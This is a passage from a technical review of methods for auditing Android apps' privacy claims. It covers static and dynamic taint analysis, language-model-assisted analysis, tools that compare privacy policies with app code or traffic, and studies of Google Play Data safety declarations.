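They collected 1,055 apps from APKPure, a site that distributes Android apps, and ran five tools on each app with a one-hour limit. They also modified apps to log their method calls, installed them on a simulated phone and used a program to send random taps and other events for up to ten minutes. This produced usable records for 356 apps. For each of these, they calculated what share of the recorded methods on SuSi's lists of sources and sinks appeared in each tool's call graph.

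FlowDroid produced a graph for about 95% of the 1,055 apps, but the typical graph left out most of the sensitive methods that the researchers recorded. Across the 344 apps that had both a FlowDroid graph and relevant records, the graph contained a median of 41.1% of the recorded methods, and in a quarter of the apps it contained less than 27%. Coverage also varied with the type of data. Across all the apps, the graphs contained 37 of the 57 recorded location methods, but only 6 of the 76 telephony methods.

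Islam and Guan switched off the taint analysis and only compared lists of methods, so the figure of 41.1% is not FlowDroid's recall for leaks. Many methods on SuSi's lists do not handle private data, so leaving them out of the graph may do no harm. FlowDroid may also represent a method by a summary instead of including it in the graph. On the other hand, detecting a leak requires a source, a sink and every call that connects them, so a graph could contain nearly all the sensitive methods and still lack a necessary call. The records are incomplete too, since random taps may not get past a login screen.

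The two measures can differ widely, as they do on DroidBench. FlowDroid's graphs contained every recorded call in only 6 of 119 DroidBench apps, yet Qiu and colleagues had found that FlowDroid, with IccTA's help, detected 81% of the leaks in much the same set. FlowDroid's recall on commercial apps could likewise be higher or lower than 41%.

Two of the other tools covered far more than FlowDroid. On the 261 apps where all five tools could be compared, median coverage was 95.6% for Gator, which analyses user interfaces, 94.0% for NatiDroid, which analyses permissions, and 36.8% for FlowDroid.

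The way the tools resolve method calls may explain part of this difference. Suppose an app calls `net.send(text)`, and 50 classes have a `send` method that fits the declared type of `net`. Gator and NatiDroid add a link to all 50. FlowDroid adds links only for the kinds of object it estimates `net` can hold. This avoids many impossible calls but misses a real one if the estimate is wrong. The tools also differ in where they start their analysis and which parts of an app they include, and Islam and Guan did not separate these causes.

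Higher coverage required more memory. Gator and NatiDroid each used about twice as much as FlowDroid. Gator failed on 322 of the 1,055 apps, usually because it ran out of memory, while NatiDroid failed on only 10. Gator's median graph had about 1.67 million links, over 120 times as many as FlowDroid's. A taint analyser that used such large graphs would have much more code to search. It would probably also raise more false alarms, because some of the extra links would represent calls that can never happen. Islam and Guan did not determine how many of the extra links represented possible calls.

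### Language models as analysts

In *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis*, Miazzo, Alecci and colleagues (2026) tried replacing the fixed rules of taint analysis with a general-purpose language model. They used a decompiler to turn each app's bytecode into readable code. The model could then request individual methods, look up where the app called them and follow the data from one method to the next. A second tool let it inspect native code. The model received no list of sources and sinks and no results from FlowDroid.

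A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash three times on each test app and the open-source Qwen3.5-27B five times. They kept only the flows that appeared in most runs. The table gives some of the F1 scores on DroidBench 3.0, excluding its cases of leaks between separate apps.

| Type of test case | FlowDroid | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
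|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Communication between components | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Implicit flows | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Reflection | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Native code | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Callbacks | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Code loaded while the app runs | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gemini's advantage was mostly in recall, which was 95% compared with FlowDroid's 42%. Part of this gap comes from FlowDroid's settings, which Miazzo and colleagues left at the defaults to reflect how people commonly use the tool. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues chose, FlowDroid scored 0.79 on 158 of the apps in DroidBench 3.0. That is still well below 0.96, though the two studies did not use exactly the same test cases.

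Gemini may also have encountered DroidBench during its training. The benchmark has been public since 2013, and comments in its source code state how many leaks an app contains. Decompiled code lacks those comments but keeps recognisable names such as `de.ecspride`. Miazzo and colleagues do not list this possibility among their study's limitations. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, cite research in which language models appeared to detect security flaws even when the code did not contain enough evidence of them, which is some reason for caution about using such models in this kind of work.

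Familiarity with the benchmark is less of a concern in the second part of the study, which used five randomly chosen apps from Google Play. The researchers added all the sources and sinks that Gemini had identified to FlowDroid's lists. Gemini still reported 17 flows that FlowDroid did not. Two specialists examined the code for each one and confirmed 16, while the other was a hallucination. In one app, the code retrieved the source method by reflection, so FlowDroid never began to track the data. Gemini also missed several flows that FlowDroid reported, although the researchers did not check whether all of those were real. The study gives no recall for the five apps because nobody knows how many flows they contain.

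A language model could therefore help someone refute a company's denial, because a person can check each path it proposes. Its failure to find a path is harder to interpret. When FlowDroid reports nothing, an analyst can list known reasons why it might have missed a leak, such as an unresolved reflective call, and look for them in the app. A language model follows no fixed rules, so the analyst can't draw up such a list for it. It may have misread a method or never opened it, and another run could give a different answer. Majority voting reduces false alarms but can also lower recall, and Miazzo and colleagues found real flows among those the vote had discarded.

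An earlier system, AndroByte, gives the model a more structured task. It starts at each call that returns private data and asks the model to summarise the method containing that call and name the methods that receive the data next. It repeats this for those methods until it finds a sink or has nothing left to examine. Khatun, Noureddine and colleagues (2025) tested AndroByte with four models small enough to run on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

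On 110 selected test apps, Gemma 3, the best of the four, had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.78 for FlowDroid. Two of the others scored slightly below FlowDroid. Gemma's advantage came mostly from fewer false alarms, 5 compared with 13. It found 78 leaks and FlowDroid found 75, but of the 17 leaks that involved callbacks, Gemma found only 9 and FlowDroid found 16.

AndroByte may also stop after finding one leak from a source and so miss a second. This would be a serious weakness in checking a denial, since the first leak might go to a log file on the phone and the second to an advertiser. None of the models in these two studies is among the strongest now available, so newer ones may do better.

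### Using the scores in an audit

The value of a clean result depends heavily on which of these tests best represents the app. Suppose again that 20% of the companies making a certain denial break it, each through a single flow. For each measured recall, the table uses the earlier formula to give the chance that a denial is false even though FlowDroid found nothing.

| Test of FlowDroid | Recall | Chance that the denial is false |
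|---|---|---|
| Its developers, 39 DroidBench apps | 93% | 2% |
| Qiu and colleagues, 109 DroidBench apps | 81% | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 158 DroidBench apps | 72% | 7% |
| Miazzo and colleagues, DroidBench with default settings | 42% | 13% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 14 Google Play apps | 14% | 18% |

The last row is only a rough guide because, instead of FlowDroid's recall, it uses the share of apps in which FlowDroid found an expected flow. A clean result would be strong evidence for the denial if FlowDroid performed as well on a commercial app as it did in its developers' test, but it would barely change the odds if FlowDroid performed as it did on the Google Play apps.

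No benchmark can establish an analyser's recall on a particular app, because apps differ in how much they use reflection, native code and other features that are hard to analyse. DroidBench does not reproduce the mix of these features found in commercial apps. Weak testing is also common beyond Android. Hermann and colleagues reviewed 246 static security analysers and concluded that their developers had evaluated them on custom benchmarks too small for a robust assessment.

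Results for each kind of difficulty are more useful to an auditor than overall scores. An auditor who knows that FlowDroid handles reflection poorly, for example, could search an app for reflective calls near the code that reads the user's location and examine them by hand. The auditor could also plant leaks in the app and count how many FlowDroid reports. This would measure FlowDroid's recall on the app being audited, but only for the kinds of leak planted. If the analyser crashes or runs out of time, the auditor should record the app as unresolved, not clean, as Islam and Guan recommend.

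## Comparisons of apps with their privacy policies

To tell whether a path from a phone's location sensor to the network contradicts an app's privacy policy, someone has to work out whether the policy covers it. This is difficult because policies and code use different terms. A policy might mention "technical information", while the code calls a method named `getDeviceId`. Researchers have built tools that match the terms in policies to those in code, and have run them on hundreds or thousands of apps at a time.

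### Matching policy phrases to Android methods

Slavin, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Framework for Detecting Privacy Policy Violations in Android Application Code*, built an early mapping between phrases in privacy policies and Android methods, largely by hand. Two investigators read the documentation of more than 6,000 Android methods and identified 154 that return private information. Six annotators then read 50 privacy policies and collected 368 phrases for information that an app can get from the phone.

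The researchers arranged these phrases in an ontology, a hierarchy that places narrower terms under broader ones, such as "IP address" under "network information". They then linked the 154 methods to 76 common phrases and their synonyms.

Deciding which phrases include which others took a lot of judgement. Two investigators built the hierarchy separately, and their versions differed in 321 places. Their agreement was 0.23 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled all but 12 of the differences by discussion. The tool therefore depends on how one team interpreted words that the policies may not define.

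Slavin and colleagues distinguished two kinds of violation. In a strong violation, the app sends a type of data that the policy does not mention. In a weak violation, the policy mentions the data only in vague terms.

The method behind the most violations in their study was `getNetworkOperatorName`, which returns the name of the user's mobile network. The researchers' map links it to the phrase "carrier network". If a game calls this method, the tool checks the game's policy as follows:

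1. It keeps only the paragraphs that contain a verb such as "collect".
2. It searches those paragraphs for phrases from the ontology. If it finds "carrier network", it treats the call as disclosed.
3. Otherwise, it looks for a broader phrase that includes "carrier network". If it finds one, the potential violation is weak. If not, it is strong. The tool ignores the very broadest terms, such as "information", because they would cover everything.
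4. It uses FlowDroid to check whether the network's name reaches a method that sends data over the internet. If FlowDroid finds no path, the tool reports no violation.

The table shows the results of these steps for five invented policies, if FlowDroid finds a path and the ontology puts "carrier network" under "network information".

| Sentence in the policy | Result | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|
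| "We collect the name of your carrier network." | No violation | Yes |
| "We collect network information." | Weak violation | Yes |
| "We collect your email address." | Strong violation | Yes |
| "We collect the name of your carrier provider." | Strong violation | No, because the phrase is missing from the ontology |
| "We do not collect the name of your carrier network." | No violation | No, because the denial is false |

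The phrase "carrier provider" caused a false alarm in the actual study. The last row shows a more serious problem for anyone who wants to test denials. Slavin and colleagues looked only for omissions and put false denials outside their scope, but a denial can still affect their tool's result. Andow, Mahmud and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* that a tool that ignores negation can wrongly find an app consistent with a policy that its behaviour contradicts.

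Slavin and colleagues ran the tool on 477 popular free apps. FlowDroid finished analyzing 375 of them within the 30 minutes allowed for each. The tool reported 402 violations, and the researchers confirmed 341 by hand, 74 strong and 267 weak. The strong violations came from 31 apps, or 8% of the 375. Another 101 apps had weak violations.

Most of the affected apps therefore had vague policies, but some vague descriptions matter more than others. Few people would feel misled if a company called the name of their mobile network "network information". People might object if it called their location "technical information", which the researchers' ontology also allows.

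The number of violations depended heavily on how finely the map distinguished types of data. When the researchers replaced the map with the broad categories from SuSi, the tool that sorts Android's sources and sinks, reported violations fell from 402 to 97. A policy that mentioned Wi-Fi access points could then seem to cover the name of the mobile network. In another test, they searched the whole policy instead of only the paragraphs about collection. They then detected just one strong violation, because even an unrelated phrase such as "social network" could count as a vague mention of network data.

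The researchers could not measure how many violations the tool missed, because nobody knew the true number. Given FlowDroid's record on commercial apps, it may have missed violations in some of the other 243 apps it finished analyzing.

### Reading thousands of policies by machine

Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Analysis of Privacy Requirements for Mobile Apps*, extended the comparison to 17,991 free Android apps, about half of which had a privacy policy. They trained classifiers on 115 hand-annotated policies. To determine whether a policy disclosed sharing location data, for example, the classifier picked out sentences containing terms such as "gps" and looked for word pairs such as "will share" and "not share".

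This system could distinguish policies that denied a practice from policies that disclosed it, but it counted a policy that did not mention the practice as a denial. The researchers did this because they read the FTC's enforcement actions as forbidding such omissions. Their results therefore do not show how many companies made false statements and how many failed to mention a practice.

The researchers' static analysis searched each app for calls to methods that return the phone's location, identifiers or contacts, and checked whether the app had the necessary permission. It did not trace the data that these methods returned. If a call came from one of ten common advertising and analytics libraries, the program recorded that the app shared the data with a third party. The researchers had examined these libraries by hand, building sample apps and decrypting the apps' network traffic, and they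 assumed that each library would behave the same way in other apps.

This made the analysis fast and robust. It took an average of 6.2 seconds per app and failed on only 0.4% of apps, whereas FlowDroid failed on 21% of the apps in Slavin and colleagues' study. But the analysis cannot distinguish an app that reads the user's location only to centre a map from one that sends the location to a server, because both make the same kind of call.

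Among 9,050 apps with policies, the system flagged 63% for undisclosed sharing of device identifiers, 41% for undisclosed collection of location data and 17% for undisclosed sharing of location data. Zimmeck and colleagues warned that some of these figures might be too high. When they checked 40 apps by hand, only 8 of the 15 flags for collecting location data were correct. If the same error rate held for all 9,050 apps, the true figure for collecting location data would be about 22%.

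The researchers also adapted the system for the California Attorney General's office, which enforces the state's requirement that online services post a privacy policy. In a trial on 20 popular apps, they compared the system's results with the office's reading of the policies. About three of the system's eight flags for collecting location data were correct, compared with 15 of its 16 flags for sharing device identifiers.

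The office's staff still found the system useful for deciding which apps to examine first. They also asked for a list of which company received which data, which the original system did not provide. Knowing the recipient helps them judge a case, since sharing someone's contact details with an advertiser is more serious under California law than sharing a device identifier alone.

### Why the recipient matters

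Andow and colleagues built PoliCheck, a tool that compares the data an app sends to each company with the statements about that company in the app's privacy policy. They ran it on 13,796 Android apps and 45,603 data flows, each consisting of one type of data sent to one recipient.

PoliCheck analyzes the policies with an earlier tool, PolicyLint, which reduces each sentence about data to a recipient, a type of data, and whether the recipient collects it. For example, PolicyLint turns "We will share your personal information with advertisers" into two statements, that the company collects personal information and that advertisers collect it.

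PoliCheck then finds every statement that covers a flow, either exactly or in broader terms. It uses one ontology for data and another for companies, so it can match a sentence about "advertisers" to Google's advertising service AdMob. It sorts the flow into one of five types based on these statements. The table gives a real example of each type. An advertising ID is an identifier that Android provides for tracking users across apps.

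| Type of disclosure | What the app sent | What the policy contained | Share of flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: the policy gives the exact data and recipient | Dr. Panda Town: Vacation sent the advertising ID to Unity, a maker of game software | A sentence naming both Unity and the advertising ID | 0.5% |
| Vague: the policy covers the flow only in broader terms | Elite Killer: SWAT sent the advertising ID to Tapjoy, an advertising company | A statement that "the advertiser" may receive a device identifier | 56% |
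| Omitted: no statement covers the flow | Flash Emoji Keyboard & Themes sent the phone number and two device identifiers to Avazu, an advertising company | A statement about the app maker's own collection of device identifiers, but none about advertisers | 32% |
| Incorrect: the policy denies the flow | Furby BOOM! sent a permanent device identifier to Unity | A promise that the company's apps "do not send the device ID or IP address" to anyone | 4% |
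| Ambiguous: the policy both admits and denies the flow | Flip Diving sent the advertising ID to AdColony, an advertising company | A statement that advertisers will use the data for targeted advertising, and a promise not to give third parties data for marketing | 8% |

PoliCheck treats a narrow denial as an exception to a broader admission. When a policy states that advertisers collect device information but that the analytics company Flurry does not collect the device's serial number, PoliCheck classifies the disclosure as incorrect if the app sends the serial number to Flurry. If the policy instead states that Flurry collects the serial number but no device information, the two statements contradict each other, and PoliCheck classifies the disclosure as ambiguous.

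The keyboard app in the table shows why the recipient matters. Its policy mentions device identifiers, so a tool that checked only the type of data would find nothing wrong. Andow and colleagues repeated their analysis while ignoring both recipients and denials, as Slavin and colleagues' tool had done. This version wrongly accepted at least one flow in 38.4% of the apps.

When the comparison included who received the data, 42.4% of the apps had at least one data flow that their privacy policies omitted or disclosed incorrectly. The policies clearly disclosed only 7 of the 42,592 flows to third parties.

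Andow and colleagues also found that 719 apps, or 5.2%, sent data that their policies denied collecting or sharing, although a table in the same paper gives 788. Most policies contain no denials, so the 5.2% understates how often denials are false. PolicyLint found at least one denial in 4,299 policies, so about one in six of the apps with such policies contradicted a denial.

The researchers checked a sample of these findings by hand and confirmed 35 of 38 incorrect disclosures, but only 18 of 25 omitted ones.

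Many of the contradictions depend on what counts as personal information. In the most common cases, apps sent advertising IDs or similar identifiers to Unity, Flurry and the analytics service Crashlytics, and 63.4% of these flows conflicted with a promise that third parties do not collect "personally identifiable information". A company could argue that an advertising ID does not identify anyone, since users can reset it. Andow and colleagues counted it as personal because about three quarters of the companies that received advertising IDs also received a permanent identifier, which would let them keep tracking someone after a reset. Furby BOOM!'s promise is harder to dispute because it mentions device IDs.

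### Recording traffic instead of reading code

PoliCheck uses dynamic analysis. The apps ran on a modified version of Android that logged when they read sensitive data. Meanwhile, one program tapped the screen at random and another recorded and decrypted the apps' network traffic. The system then searched the traffic for the sensitive values, including some encoded forms.

Andow and colleagues recorded apps' traffic instead of using static analysis for two reasons. First, recorded traffic proves that a transmission happened. Some advertising libraries decide which data to collect by reading settings from a server, so an app can contain working code for sending the user's location without ever using it. Second, recorded traffic shows where the data went. A static analyser may show that data reaches a method for sending it over the internet, but not which company receives it, because the address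 may not appear in the code. In recorded traffic, an address such as `ws.tapjoyads.com` identifies the recipient as Tapjoy.

The researchers accepted lower recall in exchange for this precision. Random tapping may never reach the screen where an app sends the data in question. The system also tracked only about a dozen types of data, mostly device identifiers, and would have missed a photo or a private message. The researchers excluded 23,488 apps because the system recorded no relevant flows from them, though some may send sensitive data under other conditions. The study's percentages therefore describe apps that the researchers observed sending data, rather than Android apps in general.

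An auditor could combine static and dynamic analysis by looking for suspicious paths in the code and then trying to trigger them on a phone. Recording which part of the code makes each network call can also identify the library responsible for a transmission, as *mopri* (2026) notes.

### Health information that users type in

Most of these studies looked for data that Android supplies, such as location. Health apps also ask users to type in symptoms, weight or medication. In code, a text field for symptoms may look much like one for a search term.

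Fan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Evaluation of GDPR Compliance Violations in Android mHealth Apps*, used a tool called HPDroid to track what users enter into apps. It displays each of an app's screens and infers the purpose of each input box from the hint inside it or the nearest label. It then treats the box as a source and uses static taint analysis, including FlowDroid, to see where the contents go.

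The researchers began with 796 health apps, of which 253 asked for information of this kind. HPDroid found that 59 of the 253 stored or sent it, and that 46 of those 59 stored or sent at least one item that their policies did not mention. The researchers checked all 46 by hand and found no false alarms.

The study counts storing data on the phone as "collecting" it, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. HPDroid found 160 instances of collection, of which 88 were entries in the phone's log and only 31 were transmissions over the internet. In all ten cases involving the user's weight, for example, the app wrote it to a log or a file. Careless logging can expose data, but a log entry does not show that the company received the data.

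Fan and colleagues also examined 20 of the 194 apps in which HPDroid had found no collection. Most used the information only for a calculation, such as an assessment of the user's health. But the researchers found that HPDroid could miss collection when the code connected a box to the rest of the app in a way the tool did not recognise.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on privacy documents, reports that comparisons of software with privacy policies still focus on phone apps, and attributes this to the mature tools for analysing apps. Most studies of websites instead use dynamic analysis, such as inspecting network traffic.

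Omissions remain common in recent tests. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) compared the policies of Spanish mobile apps with their network traffic. It found that 231 of 467 public-sector apps (49.5%) and 260 of 1,720 popular commercial apps (15.1%) sent data their policies did not declare. These figures are not directly comparable with PoliCheck's, because an app passed the 2026 test if its policy declared the type of data, regardless of who received it.

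Chen, Ahir and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher figure in *Do Privacy Policies Match with the Logs?* They used each of 1,000 Android apps by hand for 15 minutes and searched the phone's log for personal information. They found some for 607 apps and judged that the policies of 603 of those apps did not properly disclose it.

That number is weak evidence of false claims. An entry in a log may never leave the phone, as in the health study. The researchers also counted an omission whenever the policy did not mention logging, even if it disclosed collecting the same data another way. The command they describe records the whole phone's log, so some entries may have come from Android itself or from another app. The researchers noticed email addresses that did not belong to their test accounts and suggested that these were left over from earlier activity.

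Language models have made it easier to interpret policies without a fixed list of phrases. *AudAgent* (2025) presents a tool that uses several models to interpret a policy and combines their answers by voting. It then checks an AI agent's behaviour against that policy while the agent runs. A model may correctly interpret "carrier provider" as a mobile network, but it cannot determine what a company meant by a term the policy leaves undefined.

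Jain, Ghanavati and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of interpreting policies by starting from the code. In *Automated Generation of Accurate Privacy Captions from Android Source Code*, they used FlowDroid to find paths and a language model to describe them in plain English. Privacy experts preferred the best model's descriptions to the developers' own 71% of the time.

A description produced this way can still be incomplete, because the model can describe only the paths that the analysis finds. The researchers added 80 methods to FlowDroid's usual list of sources and searched 500 apps, but found valid paths from only 10 of those methods. Some of the other 70 may be rare in practice, so this does not show that FlowDroid missed any paths. But if a developer published the descriptions without checking them, the policy could omit data uses that the analysis had missed.

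### How the comparisons go wrong

*mopri* describes comparisons between policies and app behaviour as highly prone to errors, because policies have no standard format that machines can read reliably. Errors in reading the policy affect both static and dynamic audits. Ambiguity is the hardest source of error to remove, because even people who read the whole policy may disagree about its meaning. When Andow and colleagues checked 180 flows by hand, they set aside 27 as too uncertain to judge.

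Missing phrases are easier to fix, but they can produce false accusations, and they caused most of the false alarms in Slavin and colleagues' study. A tool can also miss a denial that uses an unfamiliar word. Fan and colleagues' classifiers missed a promise that data would never be "forwarded to third parties" because "forward" did not appear in their training examples. PoliCheck made most of its mistakes about omitted disclosures when a policy spread its explanation over several sentences or sections.

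A static analyser can raise a false alarm about a feature that the company has switched off on its server. A recording shows the app's behaviour only under the server settings in force during the test, so it can miss a transmission that the company enables later.

Code that the audit misses makes an app look more compliant than it is, whichever method the auditor uses, whereas a missing phrase makes it look less compliant.

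A recorded transmission that conflicts with an explicit denial, as with Furby BOOM!, is the strongest evidence against a company. An omission found by static analysis is weaker evidence because the auditor still has to confirm that the data flow occurs and that no part of the policy covers it.

### After the data leaves the phone

These audits can show that an app sends a certain type of data to a certain company, but they reveal little about what the company does with the data. Slavin and colleagues point out that even when an app sends data to a company's server, this does not prove that the company stores it.

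Researchers have also tried to test claims about why apps use data. Chen and colleagues describe PurPliance, a tool that compares an app's stated purposes with its behaviour. As with any flow check, the evidence for a purpose is indirect, and it is weakest when the app's own maker receives the data.

An app's maker can also pass the data on from its own server, where these audits can't detect it. PoliCheck recorded no flows to third parties from 622 apps, but the policies of 249 of them allowed such sharing. In 35 cases, the app sent data such as the user's location or phone number to its maker, and the policy allowed the maker to share that data with others.

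Zimmeck and colleagues note that lack of access to server code is a problem for outsiders such as regulators, but not for a company examining its own app. The company has both the app's code and the server's, so it could follow data from the phone into its own systems.

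## Google Play's data declarations and the developers who fill them in

Since July 2022, developers who publish an Android app on Google Play have had to fill in a form about the data it handles. Google shows most of the answers on the app's store page, in the Data safety section. Developers choose from fixed lists instead of writing their own sentences, so their answers take much less guesswork to interpret than a privacy policy does. Even so, researchers have found apparent errors in a large share of the forms they checked.

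### What the form asks

The form lists 38 types of data in 14 categories. Google divides location, for example, into "approximate" and "precise", with the boundary at an area of three square kilometres. For each type, the developer states whether the app collects it, shares it or both, whether users can refuse, and which of seven purposes the data serves, such as analytics or advertising. Other questions cover encryption and requests to delete data.

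Under Google's definitions, an app collects data only if it sends the data off the phone. It shares data if the data goes to a third party, whether directly from the phone or later from the developer's server. Developers must also declare any data that third-party code in their apps collects or shares, such as the user's location when an advertising library sends it to the library's maker.

Developers don't have to declare data that is encrypted so that only the sender and recipient can read it. They also don't have to declare sharing with a service provider, meaning a company that processes data on the developer's instructions, or sharing that the user has agreed to after a prominent notice in the app.

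Developers must enter data in the form even if a server processes it only "ephemerally", but Google leaves such data off the store page. Processing is ephemeral if the server keeps the data only in memory, and for no longer than it needs to answer the request. Google's example is a weather app that sends the user's location to a server to get the forecast and doesn't store the location.

### What a data path can settle

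A fixed form is easier to check than free text because an analyst can match Android's methods to Google's data types once and use the same list for every app. Developers must declare every listed type that their app collects, so leaving out location amounts to denying that the app collects it, unless an exemption applies.

Because of the exemptions, the weather app's store page can correctly omit location even if FlowDroid finds a real path from the phone's location to the network. Whether the omission is correct depends on what the server does with the location, which can't be determined from the code on the phone.

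| Part of the form | What an auditor can learn from the app | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | Whether the app can send this type of data off the phone | Whether the developer could read the data, if the app encrypts it first |
| Shared | Whether the app sends data directly to another company | Whether that company is a service provider, and what the developer's server passes on |
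| Processed ephemerally | Whether the data goes to a server | Whether the server stores it |
| Purpose | Who receives the data, which may suggest a purpose | What the recipient does with it |
| Encrypted in transit | Whether the app uses an encrypted connection | Little, if the auditor has covered all the app's traffic |
| Deletion on request | Whether the app offers a way to ask | Whether the developer deletes the data |

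Purpose is hard to identify even in code that an expert can read. In *Which Code Statements Implement Privacy Behaviors in Android Applications?*, Su, Bansal and colleagues (2025) gave 18 programmers Android methods, each labelled with a purpose such as advertising, and asked them to pick the three statements in each method most relevant to that purpose. The programmers' choices were highly subjective. An auditor has a harder task, because nobody has labelled the code with its true purpose.

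The form also has no separate entry for training an AI model. A developer might put training under analytics, which Google defines to include making "future performance improvements". The store page would then look the same whether the developer trained a model on users' messages or only studied them to fix bugs.

### Comparing the forms with what apps do

In *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here*, Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024) ran each of 4,986 popular free apps on a phone for five minutes. They tested the apps in September 2022 and again in March, June and September 2023, using the current version each time. In the last round, 81% of the apps still on Google Play had at least one mismatch with their data declarations. About 69% collected data without declaring it, and 44% shared data without declaring it.

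The figure for collection is probably too high by Google's definition. The researchers counted data as collected when an app called an Android method that returned it, even if the data never left the phone. Zimmeck and colleagues' static analysis had the same weakness. Some of the data was also fairly innocuous, such as whether the phone was overheating.

The figure for sharing comes from recorded network traffic, so the data did leave the phone. But the researchers may have counted some transmissions that Google does not define as sharing. For example, they criticise Skype for declaring the data it collects but not "that the data is also sent over the network", although Google classes sending data to the app's own maker as collection, not sharing. Many of the other recipients were internet or hosting companies, which might qualify as service providers. On the other hand, the researchers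 missed some sharing because they could not detect data that apps had encrypted separately or heavily disguised.

The exemption for consent explains few of these mismatches. Of the 1,735 apps with undeclared sharing in September 2023, 1,418 never showed a request for consent.

Developers rarely corrected their forms. Of the 3,363 apps with mismatches in March 2023, only 81 had none in June, while 72 apps that had matched their forms no longer did.

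In *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?*, Khedkar, Mondal and Bodden (2024) used static analysis instead. Their program searched 20 apps for input boxes, permissions and calls to methods that return personal data. It didn't trace whether the data reached the network.

The researchers picked the 20 apps from a set of 70 popular ones because the apps' forms already seemed to declare too much or too little. A later paper, *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure* (Khedkar, Schlichtig and colleagues, 2026), overstates the finding by summarising it as showing that none of the 20 most downloaded apps on Google Play disclosed their data collection correctly.

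The test doesn't show, for example, that the messaging app Signal filled in its form incorrectly. Signal declared only the user's phone number, but the program found 70 permissions and code for reading other data, such as the phone's IP address. The researchers concluded that Signal had declared too little. However, Signal encrypts messages end to end, and Google exempts data that only the sender and recipient can read. Google also states that a permission needs no declaration if the app doesn't collect or share the data.

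Instagram's form, by contrast, declared every category of data, including health and calendar data, for which the researchers found no matching permissions. A developer who declares everything can't be accused of leaving anything out, but users can't tell what the app collects.

### Comparing the forms with privacy policies

Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2026), in *PrivPRISM*, used language models to extract data types from 3,400 privacy policies covering 7,770 popular games. They compared each policy with the Google Play data declaration for the most downloaded game it covered, and the two differed in 53% of cases. Among 1,254 policies for other kinds of app, they differed in about 61%.

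The policies usually mentioned more data than the forms. On average, a game's policy covered 82% of the data types its form declared as collected, but the form covered only 24% of those in the policy. The 24% average is hard to reconcile with the finding that 47% of the policy-form pairs matched perfectly, since those pairs alone should have raised it to at least 47%. The averages may leave out pairs in which neither document declared any data.

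A policy can mention more data than a game's form without contradicting it, because about 65% of the games shared a policy with other apps, and the policy might describe data that only one of those apps collects. To test this, Silva and colleagues combined the forms of all the games that shared a policy. The forms' coverage of the policies rose by about 9 percentage points, so shared policies explain only part of the gap.

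Khatun, Noureddine and colleagues (2026) found in *Disclosure Divergence* that over 90% of 6,051 apps had at least one mismatch between form and policy. This figure is very sensitive to mistakes in reading the policies because the researchers compared 28 entries per app, one for collection and one for sharing in each of Google's 14 categories. If their language model misread 5% of the entries, independently of one another, an app whose documents agreed would still have about a 76% chance (1 − 0.95²⁸) of showing a mismatch. Their finding that about a third of all entries disagreed is less sensitive to such errors.

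Mozilla's *PNI Google Play Store Research Report 2023*, an earlier comparison done by hand, also found widespread problems. It rated only 6 of 40 popular apps as having few or no discrepancies between their forms and policies.

### Why developers get the form wrong

Khedkar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 41 Android developers about the form and analysed 172 online discussions of it, involving 642 other developers.

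Of the 41 people surveyed, 16 (39%) sorted their app's data into Google's categories by hand and 15 (37%) did no sorting. The researchers suggest that developers who skip this step may select every category, select none or guess. But several respondents said their apps collected no personal data, so they may have had nothing to sort. They could also have been mistaken, since a library can collect data without the developer realising.

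Respondents were generally confident that they knew what data their apps collected, but less confident about how to declare it. These are self-ratings that nobody checked against the apps. One respondent complained of not having full control over the data that third-party libraries collect.

Third-party libraries were the most common subject of the online discussions, coming up in 65 of 172. Developers mentioned Google's AdMob and Firebase most often. In another 41 discussions, they asked whether they had to declare a particular item, such as a crash report or the location stored inside a photo. Some also struggled with terms such as "ephemeral" and with the difference between collecting and sharing data.

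Checks, Google's paid service for helping developers with the form, hasn't removed these difficulties. Of the thirteen respondents who had used it, five found the form easy to complete and five found it challenging.

The person who fills in the form may not have written the app. One respondent said releases were the compliance team's responsibility, and another developer declined to take the survey because a compliance team handled all such paperwork. A compliance team may understand the legal terms better than a programmer but know less about which libraries the app contains.

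The survey is too small to show how common these practices are. Even if the 41 respondents had been a random sample, the 37% figure would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. They were volunteers, and only 15 of the more than 150 developers the researchers contacted on LinkedIn took part. People with strong views about the form may have been more likely to answer.

The online discussions add variety but have a different bias, because people tend to ask for help when they are stuck. The total of 642 also includes everyone who took part in a discussion, even those who may only have answered someone else's question. The discussions are good evidence of the kinds of mistakes developers make, but not of how many developers make them.

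### What Google checks

Google reviews each form before publishing it, but says the review is "not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of the answers. Google holds developers solely responsible for the answers. If it finds that a developer has misrepresented an app's practices, it requires a correction and may block updates or remove the app.

Google does catch some errors. In 13 of the discussions that Khedkar and colleagues collected, Google had told developers that it detected their app sending undeclared data off the phone. Other developers had declared that their app encrypted data in transit, and Google told them it had detected unencrypted traffic. Google must examine how at least some apps behave, but a published form is not evidence that the app passed such a test.

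Developers can also pay for an independent security review and display a badge on the store page. Google warns that this review may not cover the accuracy of the form. In September 2023, Arkalakis and colleagues found mismatches in 9 of the 27 apps with the badge.

They also tested 99 of Google's own apps and found mismatches in 47. None of the mismatches came from third-party code. As in their main study, some of these apps may have read the data without sending it anywhere.

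### Mistakes and deception

Before calling a declaration wrong, an auditor has to confirm that the data leaves the phone and that no exemption applies. The auditor then knows that the form is inaccurate, but not whether the developer meant to mislead anyone.

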